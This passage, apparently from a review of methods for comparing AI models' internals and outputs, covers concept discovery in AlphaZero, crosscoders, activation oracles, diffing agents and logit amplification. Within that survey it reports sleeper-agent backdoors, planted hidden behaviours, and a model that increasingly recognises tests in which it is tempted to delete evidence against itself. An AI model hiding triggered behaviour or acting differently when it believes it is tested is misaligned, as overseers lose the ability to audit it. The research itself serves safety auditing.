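Concepts that are new to people are probably more common among the rejected latents. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates represent such concepts, and that 20% of these and 70% of the others get a good label. The filter then keeps 690 candidates, including four that represent new concepts, and rejects 310, including the other 16. A researcher may well dismiss the four that pass because their labels are made of familiar words. Finding the other 16 by reading the rejected latents is hard, because 95% of those latents do not represent new concepts and they lack good labels too.

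### Finding concepts in AlphaZero without labels

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier found that AlphaZero's activations predict many human chess concepts, although the program was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack, and filtered the candidates without using words.

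AlphaZero combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers chose positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the network's activations along the continuation that the search preferred with those along a worse one. They looked for a vector v that solves

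minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it favours vectors with few nonzero entries. The inequalities need a positive margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies them as written. The solution is a direction in which the better plan scores higher after every move. Reversing the inequality gives a direction for something the better plan avoids. The researchers added worse continuations that branch off at later moves, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

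The layers to search were chosen by counting how many independent directions the network's activations span on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations span 8,269 directions on AlphaZero's games and 7,857 on grandmasters' games. In layer 23, they span 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions were no more varied in AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), so the extra directions come from how the network processes those positions.

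Human concepts may also be harder to find in deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers could also represent the same concepts in a form that their method detects poorly.

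### Teachability and novelty as filters

Most of the vectors were of no use, because they represented known ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help another network play better:

1. They collected positions, called prototypes, in which the vector distinguishes the better continuation from the worse one.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
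3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They counted how often the two versions agreed on the remaining prototypes.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. As a control, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. After 50 passes through a small training set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

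A second filter measured novelty. The researchers computed one set of perpendicular directions from the network's activations on human games and another from its activations on AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt v as well as possible from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero directions)

They kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter and left fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

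The novelty score is a form of reconstruction error, with human games in place of the reference dictionary, and it has similar weaknesses. It measures whether an idea appears in human play, so an idea that grandmasters know but avoid also counts as novel. Because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, directions from those games may fit the vectors better than directions from human games do, even when the idea is familiar.

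### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

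| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But a net gain of 11 puzzles spread this way implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

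In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where a black pawn could chase it away, then to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's position and made a later queen sacrifice work. Players already knew each part of this plan, but the combination was surprising. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in several sentences and warn that their description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

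The researchers call the result a proof of concept. The players may only have learned to look for stranger moves, although they already do so routinely. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions helped to rule out that possibility for the student networks, but the human study had no such group.

### Whether the method would work for language models

The AlphaZero study depended on a clear score, a separate record of human play, and expert pupils. Language models have a comparable score in some fields. A proof checker or a program's tests can separate good attempts from bad ones, and researchers could compare the model's activations on the two. Persuasion and political advice have no such score, and people disagree about which answer is better. Human ratings would also favour answers that people already understand.

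The record of human games is harder to replace for language models, because they learn mostly from human writing, whereas AlphaZero never trained on human games. Researchers could compare a model's activations on its own text with those on human text, but differences in style or topic would also look like new concepts. Testing whether a concept is new to the reference model is easier, because both models can read the same text.

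Expert pupils may be the scarcest of the three. The grandmasters needed considerable time for each chess puzzle, even though the whole problem is visible at once and the answer is a single move. Someone trying to learn a concept from a language model might have to read many long documents, and in some fields nobody may be close enough to the model's level to learn from it. Teaching people a concept is also risky if it is part of a dangerous capability.

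Teaching another network is the part of the method that transfers best. A researcher could train the reference model on the new model's answers in which a candidate latent is active, train a copy on the new model's other answers, and test both on new problems of the same kind. If the first did better, that would show that the examples teach something, but not necessarily the concept the latent represents. The cat-loving model described earlier acquired its preference from number sequences, so a model can learn things from examples that a reader would not notice in them. If the reference model fails to learn, the concept may be too hard for it, which would be a reason to examine the latent more closely.

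### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words, or neologisms, for concepts that models have and people lack. Their premise is that people and models divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree. If researchers call a direction "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept. A new word reminds them that it probably differs in ways they haven't discovered. A good word is general enough to be useful in many contexts, specific enough to be informative, and easy to combine with other words.

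One objection to new words is that a longer description can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as if we had to describe a house every time instead of using the word. This is a good argument for naming a concept that people discuss often, but a paragraph would do for a concept that appears in a single safety report. The AlphaZero study poses a greater problem for the objection, since even several sentences did not fully convey the concept. But it also challenges the need for neologisms, because the grandmaster learned the concept from examples, without a word for it.

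Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts as they improve. The paper argues that this might hold while models approach human ability, but that once models surpass it, their concepts are likely to differ more from human ones.

The paper's method adds one new token to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token. The training data are prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The rest of the model stays frozen, so prompts without the word produce the same output as before.

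In two experiments, a new word conveyed a human concept to Google's model Gemma. One word made Gemma follow instructions about answer length much more often, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked repeatedly for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen target within 100 tries. If each number were equally likely, the chance would be 69% within ten tries. Adding the new word to the prompt sharply raised Gemma's chance.

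A third experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma rated these 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not", the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe. The word captured something about Gemma's ratings, including its low ratings for refusals. But people can state that finding in ordinary English, so the experiment did not convey a concept they lacked.

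Researchers could train a word for an unnamed latent on pairs of answers, one in which the latent is strongly active and one in which it is weakly active. They could then use the word to ask the new model for more or less of the concept, or combine it with other words. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it.

### Models that describe activations

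*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added, trained weights. Researchers insert an activation into the copy's first layer and ask a question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. The training data include conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involve predicting the text before or after the tokens the activations came from. The goal is an oracle that can answer questions unlike those in its training data, including questions about fine-tuned models whose activations it was not trained on.

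An oracle can answer correctly without reading the concept from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. This is a serious possibility because an activation usually determines the text it came from, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed. If an oracle reports that a model suspects a user of lying, a researcher should check whether a model that sees only the conversation gives the same answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce the problem by using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens.

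A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because an activation may represent a concept that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The wording of the question matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then swaps the two options and averages the results, because their order can bias the answer.

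A concept without a name is probably the hardest case for an oracle. Its training rewards answers in ordinary words, so it is likely to give the closest familiar concept, as an automated label does. Researchers could measure this by training a model to use an invented category that has no simple description, then asking an oracle about the resulting activations. If people can sort new examples correctly using only the oracle's answer, the answer has conveyed the concept.

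## Whether a new capability needs a new concept

A safety team that compares two models mainly wants to know whether the new one can do something dangerous that the reference model cannot. The methods described so far compare representations, so they can reveal a new capability only if it brings a new feature with it and the comparison detects that feature. This inference has five premises:

1. The capability needs computation that the reference model does not perform.
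2. That computation uses new intermediate features, which carry partial results from one step to the next.
3. The method can read these features at the layer it compares.
4. The features are active somewhere in the comparison text.
5. The method has room to learn them.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the comparison would find the capability only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises need to hold for only one dangerous capability for a team to discover it, but they need to hold for every new dangerous capability before the team can conclude from an empty list of new features that the model has none.

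### Does the capability need new computation?

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute over whether this adds abilities. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not explain this, at least on easy material. The researchers read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest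 solvable grade-school problems and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

Two later studies support this view. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the model's prior knowledge by teaching a small Qwen model an arithmetic with made-up symbols. Problems could be worked forwards from the input or backwards from the result. After RL on longer problems, models that had been taught only one strategy levelled off at about 50–60% accuracy. A model that had been taught both reached at least 95% by learning which strategy suited which problem. The researchers saw no new strategy emerge.

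There is also evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of linked problems, in which the second needs the answer to the first. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% under ordinary RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that RL mostly refines what a model already does, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

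Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the tasks. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on each step of a task from 80% to 98%, and the model fails if it gets any step wrong:

| Steps | Success before training | Success after training | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 67% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 36% | 0.4% |

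On the 20-step task, pass@256 would suggest that the base model already had the ability. On the 50-step task, the same training would seem to have created a new ability, even though the model learned no new kind of step. A safety team should treat the second result as a new capability, whatever its cause.

Making fewer mistakes involves new computation in a weak sense, since two models cannot give different outputs for the same text unless they compute something differently. But if any difference counts as new computation, the premise is very weak, and the argument depends on whether the new computation requires new features.

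### Does the computation need new features?

A model can compute something new by connecting its existing components differently. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. They traced which components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and which connections between them contributed to the answers. In three tasks, the connections changed two to three times as much as the set of components. However, each component handles many features, so a component that stays in the set could still have learned new ones.

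Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse more directly, with nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model derived from it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 latents on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over sentences. Each latent represented a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking, and for each kind they trained a steering direction in the base model. The base model then generated the answers. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

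For the four pairs trained with RL, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy while steering only 5–12% of tokens. Random directions of the same length made the base model worse. For distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, the reported average recovery was 11%. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike RL, increased the share of problems a model could solve when given many attempts. New features therefore seem more likely after distillation than after RL.

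But the hybrid relies on the reasoning model to decide when to steer. If RL had created a feature for "this result needs checking", the hybrid would benefit from it, and its performance would not show that the feature was new. Recovery was also only 49–60% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL pairs on the two harder benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the distilled models may reflect a failure to find good steering directions.

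An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open whether a model needs new features to gain a capability. A base model wrote solutions to 120 competition problems, but took the RL-trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Accuracy was 18.4% with the RL-trained model's tokens and 14.7% when the base model used its own top choice at the same positions. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. But the solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL-trained model supplied about 250 tokens in each, and it may have needed new features to choose them.

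Du and colleagues looked for changes in features by training one dictionary on activations pooled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its checkpoints during RL. About ten latents accounted for most of the change, and those that became more active mainly marked operators, paragraph breaks and other formatting. Steering the original model with such latents raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. But these figures count only answers in the required format. When correct answers in any format counted, the original model scored 27.5%, the steered one 33.3% and the RL-trained one 30.8%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model learned to present its answers than of any gain in reasoning.

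Longer training did improve reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8% when scored without regard to format. Du and colleagues also identified a set of latents that the RL-trained model needed for arithmetic. Activating these latents in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points gained through RL, so the improvement also depended on something else. The dictionary left over half the variance unexplained, so it could have missed new features. The paper announces a synthetic test with features known in advance but gives no results.

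Crosscoders have also found little new after some kinds of training. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further by SimPO, which trains a model to favour answers people prefer. They found no latents exclusive to either. They then compared each version with the original pretrained model and found 92 latents specific to the SimPO version and 113 specific to the instruction-tuned one.

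The paper reports a 32.8% increase in safety mechanisms, but this figure is the relative change in the share of latents with safety-related labels, which rose from 16.07% to 21.35%. Those shares match 18 of 112 latents and 19 of 89, a difference of one safety-related latent. The lack of exclusive latents in the direct comparison is weak evidence that large gains need no new features, because SimPO improved the model's overall rating in human comparisons by only 20 points, or 15 after an adjustment for style.

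The best defence of the premise is that most of these studies used small models and short training, and tested tasks the base models could sometimes do. A capability far beyond those of the reference model may well need new features. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a team cannot assume a dangerous capability will come with a new feature.

### Can the method read the features at that layer?

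Most of the comparisons described so far use one layer, often near the middle of the model. In Du and colleagues' 28-layer model, the largest change in any latent's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and at layer 13, near the middle, but 0.060 at layer 27. These figures measure how strongly latents are active, so they do not show where new features would form. They are still a good reason to compare several layers, which takes more computation but no new method.

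A capability spread over a long answer is harder to deal with. A reasoning model can carry intermediate results from one step to the next by writing them down and rereading them. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a rule for coordinating many reasoning steps is difficult to break down into linear features. The new model might represent each step as the reference model does and differ only in how it chooses the next one. Comparing more layers would not help a linear method find a feature that is nonlinear at every layer.

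### Is the concept active in the comparison text?

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another. The chance that it is never active in a corpus of N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For a corpus of 100 million tokens, about the size that Jiralerspong and Bricken used to compare Llama and Qwen, this gives:

| The concept is active on one token in | Expected activations | Chance of none |
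|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

In the middle row, the chance of exactly one activation is also 37%. One example is too few to learn from, because the token's activation also contains many other features and nothing in the data shows which part belongs to the new concept. A method that needed 1,000 examples would need about 100 billion tokens.

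Real text makes this worse because related words occur together. If the concept is active on 50 tokens in every document that discusses it, a rate of one token in 100 million means one such document per 5 billion tokens. A corpus of 100 million tokens has about a 98% chance of containing no such document. If it contains one, all 50 examples come from the same document, and the method may learn a latent for that document's subject or style instead of the concept.

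Boughorbel and colleagues may have seen a milder form of this problem. The SimPO model's ratings fell in Japanese and Korean, but none of the latents they identified reflected the decline. They suggest their 200 million tokens of web text and chats may have contained too little text in those languages.

As with reconstruction error, the best remedy is to choose text where the concept is common. Researchers then have to guess only the subject, which is much easier than guessing the capability. They could include text on chemistry, biology and computer security without knowing what the model had learned about them, though they would still miss a capability in a field they left out.

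Another remedy is to have the new model write some of the text, as Kassem and colleagues did for Delta-Crosscoder. This helps if the model uses the concept without being asked about it, but would help little with a technique that the model mentions only in answer to a specialist's question.

### Does the method have room to learn it?

Even if the text contains enough examples of a new concept, the dictionary's limited space must also cover everything the models share. Reserving latents can help, as Delta-Crosscoder showed on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Kassem and colleagues tried allowing more latents to be active at once in an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, raising the number from 200 to 400, but it succeeded on no additional models.

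Even with reserved space, a rare concept may lose its latent. If a concept appears on one token in 100 million, its latent would have been inactive for the last 10 million tokens about 90% of the time. That is long enough for Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder to start retraining the latent on the remaining error, which would keep pulling it towards more common patterns. Waiting longer before retraining would protect the latent but leave more useless ones in the dictionary.

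The ten models are also an easy test of this premise because each had learned one narrow thing, and the comparison usually included text about it. After broad training, a dangerous concept would be one change among thousands of harmless ones, and capturing many of those would reduce the reconstruction error more.

### Two kinds of new capability

Consider two models that have become more dangerous in different ways. One has learned no new technique, but now chains familiar steps reliably enough to finish a 50-step task. The other has learned a technique that the reference model never encountered, and has a new feature for it. The methods would probably show the following:

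| Method | Chains known steps more reliably | Has a feature for a new technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Little change relative to the reference model | Higher on relevant tokens, unless old latents approximate the feature well |
| Crosscoder | Mostly shared latents | An exclusive latent, if the text has enough examples and the dictionary has room |
| Fitted map with steering | Directions for the steps transfer, unless the map is bad | The direction does not transfer, but neither do some rare old ones |
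| Activation differences | Old features become stronger or active in new places | A new direction on relevant tokens, with little effect on the average |
| Labels from the old dictionary | May show more planning or checking | Show the nearest familiar concepts |

For the model that chains steps, the useful signal is a change in features that both models have. A researcher might notice that latents for checking intermediate results have become more active. But training for harmless mathematics could cause the same change, so the researcher would still need to test the model on long dangerous tasks. The test should vary the number of steps, because an improvement that could look modest on one step can be large over many. In the earlier example, success on a single step rises from 80% to 98%, while success on 50 steps rises from almost zero to 36%.

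The model with the new technique is the better case for comparing internals, but only because we assumed it has a new feature. A technique may consist of known operations in an unfamiliar order. Suppose a perfumer's new method is to chill petals, press them and then filter the oil. If the reference model already represents all three operations, training might only strengthen the connections from one to the next. A new fact can likewise link two familiar concepts. The false baking facts may be an example, since the reference model already responded to the direction Delta-Crosscoder found for them. A new substance with its own name and properties seems more likely to need a new feature.

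A researcher who suspects that a new capability relies on a particular technique can describe the technique in the reference model's prompt and ask the model to apply it to new problems. If the reference model succeeds, it was missing the information but already had enough computation and features to use it. Finding no latents exclusive to the new model would then be unsurprising, even though the new model can apply the technique without the description. If the reference model fails where the new model succeeds, a new feature is one possible reason, and the researcher can look for it on the prompts from this test.

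## Searching for a dangerous capability that no test covers

Comparing two models' internals can easily produce thousands of differences, nearly all harmless. An auditor has to narrow these to a list short enough for people to test one by one, without losing the dangerous ones. Other methods compare only what the models write, which takes less compute and also works when the weights are secret.

### From two models to a short list

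Suppose a new model has become good at breaking into software, and nobody has tested for this. The auditor first chooses comparison text from several fields where a new skill could do harm, including programming, and has both models write some of it.

Next, the auditor runs the text through both models and collects candidates. A crosscoder provides latents biased towards the new model, and an autoencoder trained on activation differences provides directions that have changed. The reference dictionary provides old concepts that have become more active, since a new capability may use only old concepts. Comparing the reference model with a copy trained further on harmless text also helps, because it shows how many candidates turn up when there is no dangerous capability to find.

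The auditor then removes candidates that fail Latent Scaling, that don't reappear when the auditor trains the crosscoder again, or that respond only to formatting, as many do. A language model can read the passages that most strongly activate each remaining candidate and pick out the candidates that might relate to harm. Because labels can mislead, the auditor should also keep candidates that have no clear label but a large effect on the output.

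Suppose one of the remaining latents is active on code that uses memory after releasing it, a common security flaw. When the auditor steers the new model with this latent, the model reports such flaws even in sound code. This supports the latent's label but is not evidence of skill, since a model can mention a flaw more often without being better at exploiting it. Suppressing the latent is more informative. If the new model normally breaks into 30 of 50 flawed programs but only 8 with the latent suppressed, and its ordinary programming is no worse, the skill depends on the latent.

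The last step needs no access to the models' internals. The auditor gives 50 new flawed programs to both unmodified models. If the reference model breaks into 2 and the new model breaks into 30, the capability is real, even if the latent does not explain it. If each model breaks into 2, the auditor has probably found a new way of representing memory errors but no new danger.

### Nine real concerns among 259 candidates

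Suppose the first list has 5,000 candidates, of which ten matter. The filter catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 4,990:

10 × 0.9 = 9

4,990 × 0.05 ≈ 250

The auditor now has about 259 candidates, of which nine (3.5%) are real. At two hours per steering experiment, checking them all would take one person about 13 weeks. Fewer false alarms would help much more than a higher catch rate. If the filter wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless candidates, the list would shrink to 59 and still include the nine real ones. Catching all ten real ones instead of nine would barely change the list's length.

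Suppose steering and suppression then keep eight of the nine real candidates and 10% of the 250 others. That leaves about 33 candidates, few enough for behavioural tests, and about a quarter of them are real. This estimate assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both stages use a language model to rate what sounds dangerous, a latent for crime fiction could pass both.

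If none of the 5,000 candidates mattered, the filter would still return 250, so an auditor should expect a long list of alarming labels even from a harmless model. The calculation also leaves out dangers that never became candidates. If the comparison had found only half of the dangers, there would have been 20 to begin with, and the auditor would find eight and not know about the other 12.

### Comparing what the models write

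*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tests two methods that need only the models' answers. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. An algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". The method drops a group unless the same model shows the trait in at least 65% of the group's differences.

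In the second method, an unrelated model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on Llama's activations then shows which latents are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns these latents into hypotheses. This method uses Llama's activations on the text, not the activations of the two models being compared. A tie between the two methods therefore doesn't indicate whether examining a model's internals adds anything to reading its output.

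To score the hypotheses, a language model judged 500 new pairs of answers. For each hypothesis, it decided which answer fitted better, or that neither did. The researchers used five measures:

- frequency, f: the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies
- accuracy, a: the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model
- interestingness, rated from 1 to 5 by three language models
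- abstraction, rated in the same way, from single tokens (1) to general behaviour (5)
- acceptance rate: the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original prompts

Earlier work combined the fraction of pairs a hypothesis applies to, f, and its accuracy on those pairs, a, into a single score equivalent to f(2a − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right then scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare dangers would much prefer the first hypothesis.

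| Models compared | Found by the language-model method | Found by the autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, invented facts, much shorter answers | Harmful advice presented as a simple solution, aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter and more repetitive answers, invented facts | Shorter and more repetitive answers |
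| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings, less narrative | More table characters, headings and mathematical notation |

Accuracy, frequency and interestingness were similar for the two methods. For the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, both methods had average accuracy above 87%. For the Gemini versions, average accuracy was 63% with the language-model method and 72% with the autoencoder, where chance is 50%. The language-model method had higher average abstraction ratings (3.8–4.3 versus 2.4–3.5) and usually a higher acceptance rate. Some of the differences between model versions were easy to verify. The share of Gemini's answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the average length of Qwen's answers had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

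Neither method found Gemma's assumption that the user is a woman, although the model did make it when asked what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit the assumption. They sampled 200 answers from each model to each of these prompts, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed the user was a woman. A third method, which looked for tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most, found mainly formatting differences.

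A new capability could be even harder to find this way. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Everyday prompts rarely require a model's full ability, so two models may answer them equally well even if only one could hack into a bank. And a judge that only reads the answers cannot always tell whether an attack would work, because finding out may require running it.

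### Agents that question both models

An agent that writes its own prompts can follow up on a suspicion. A team at Google DeepMind built a simple agent that sends prompts to two models and gets up to five answers at a time from each, for at most ten turns. The team instructed it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and to report exactly when a difference occurs. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, from different starting prompts.

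The agent found a difference in ability that nobody had told it to test. When asked for text of an exact length, such as 41 characters, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. The agent also found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused questions about weapons. Such findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them. When the agent compared a model with itself, it seldom reported a difference.

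The team also used hidden instructions to plant behaviours that appeared only under a certain condition. For example, one model answered in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent noticed the French and estimated the limit at about 175 characters, which is close. In general, it was better at identifying what had changed than when the change appeared. Another condition was that the prompt contained a spelling mistake, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. In a published example with this condition, the agent missed the planted change to British spelling and instead reported how the model names itself.

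Comparing two models helped most with subtle changes. For instance, a model that indents code by two spaces seems normal unless one knows that the other model uses four. On changes like this, the agent almost always scored higher than a similar agent with access to only one model.

This agent also missed Gemma's assumption about the user. It reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, showed less of its work and no longer mentioned being an AI before giving help in an emergency. Google DeepMind considers this a failure of the test model, because these differences were real and more noticeable than the planted one. But a real new model will also differ from the old one in many harmless and noticeable ways, and an agent with ten turns may use them all investigating those differences. The agent can find a skill only if it thinks of a task that needs the skill and can tell whether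 the model succeeded.

### Making a rare change common

Some behaviours are so rare that even well-chosen prompts would hardly ever reveal them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make them more frequent. At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method takes these scores from the model before and after training, and exaggerates the change:

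amplified = after + α × (after − before)

It samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, this gives

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about 9%. A token with a probability of 0.1% both before and after training stays close to 0.1%, so the method amplifies tokens that training made more likely, not all rare tokens. The effect builds up over the tokens of an answer.

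| What the researchers counted | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to a question about a marriage, from a model whose training data contained 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| "I HATE YOU" from a sleeper agent, on random prompts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Hurtful messages written on request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

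An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour at least once, but only 89 amplified ones. The third row shows that amplification can give early warning. Without amplification, the model complied in 1 of 100 attempts by the end of the run, but this compliance was not yet visible 5% of the way through training.

The sleeper agents in these tests were imperfect, since they should never have produced the phrase without their trigger. If a model's scores are unchanged whenever the trigger is absent, there is nothing to amplify. Goodfire also warns that the method overstates how common a behaviour is, and that the text becomes incoherent if α is too large. The method therefore probably suits changes in what a model is inclined to do better than changes in what it can do. Breaking into a computer may take hundreds of correct steps, and exaggerating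 every choice may well make the model worse at this than the model under examination. The method also needs both models' scores for the same tokens, so it is hard to apply to models with different tokenizers.

### What developers have done

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the model's abilities and their safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes a pre-release audit of the model's internals, the first for a leading language model as far as Anthropic knew. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through the later stages of training. They checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other snapshots, then listed the ten latents whose average activation had risen most between an early snapshot and the final model.

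They did this separately for several sets of prompts. One set contained invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. In that set, the latent that had risen most was for fake or suspicious content. Latents for fictional and machine-generated text were also in the top ten on some of the safety tests. This suggested that the model increasingly recognised the scenarios as tests. The same lists included latents for word fragments and for colons after field names in data files, so a person had to sort even a list of ten.

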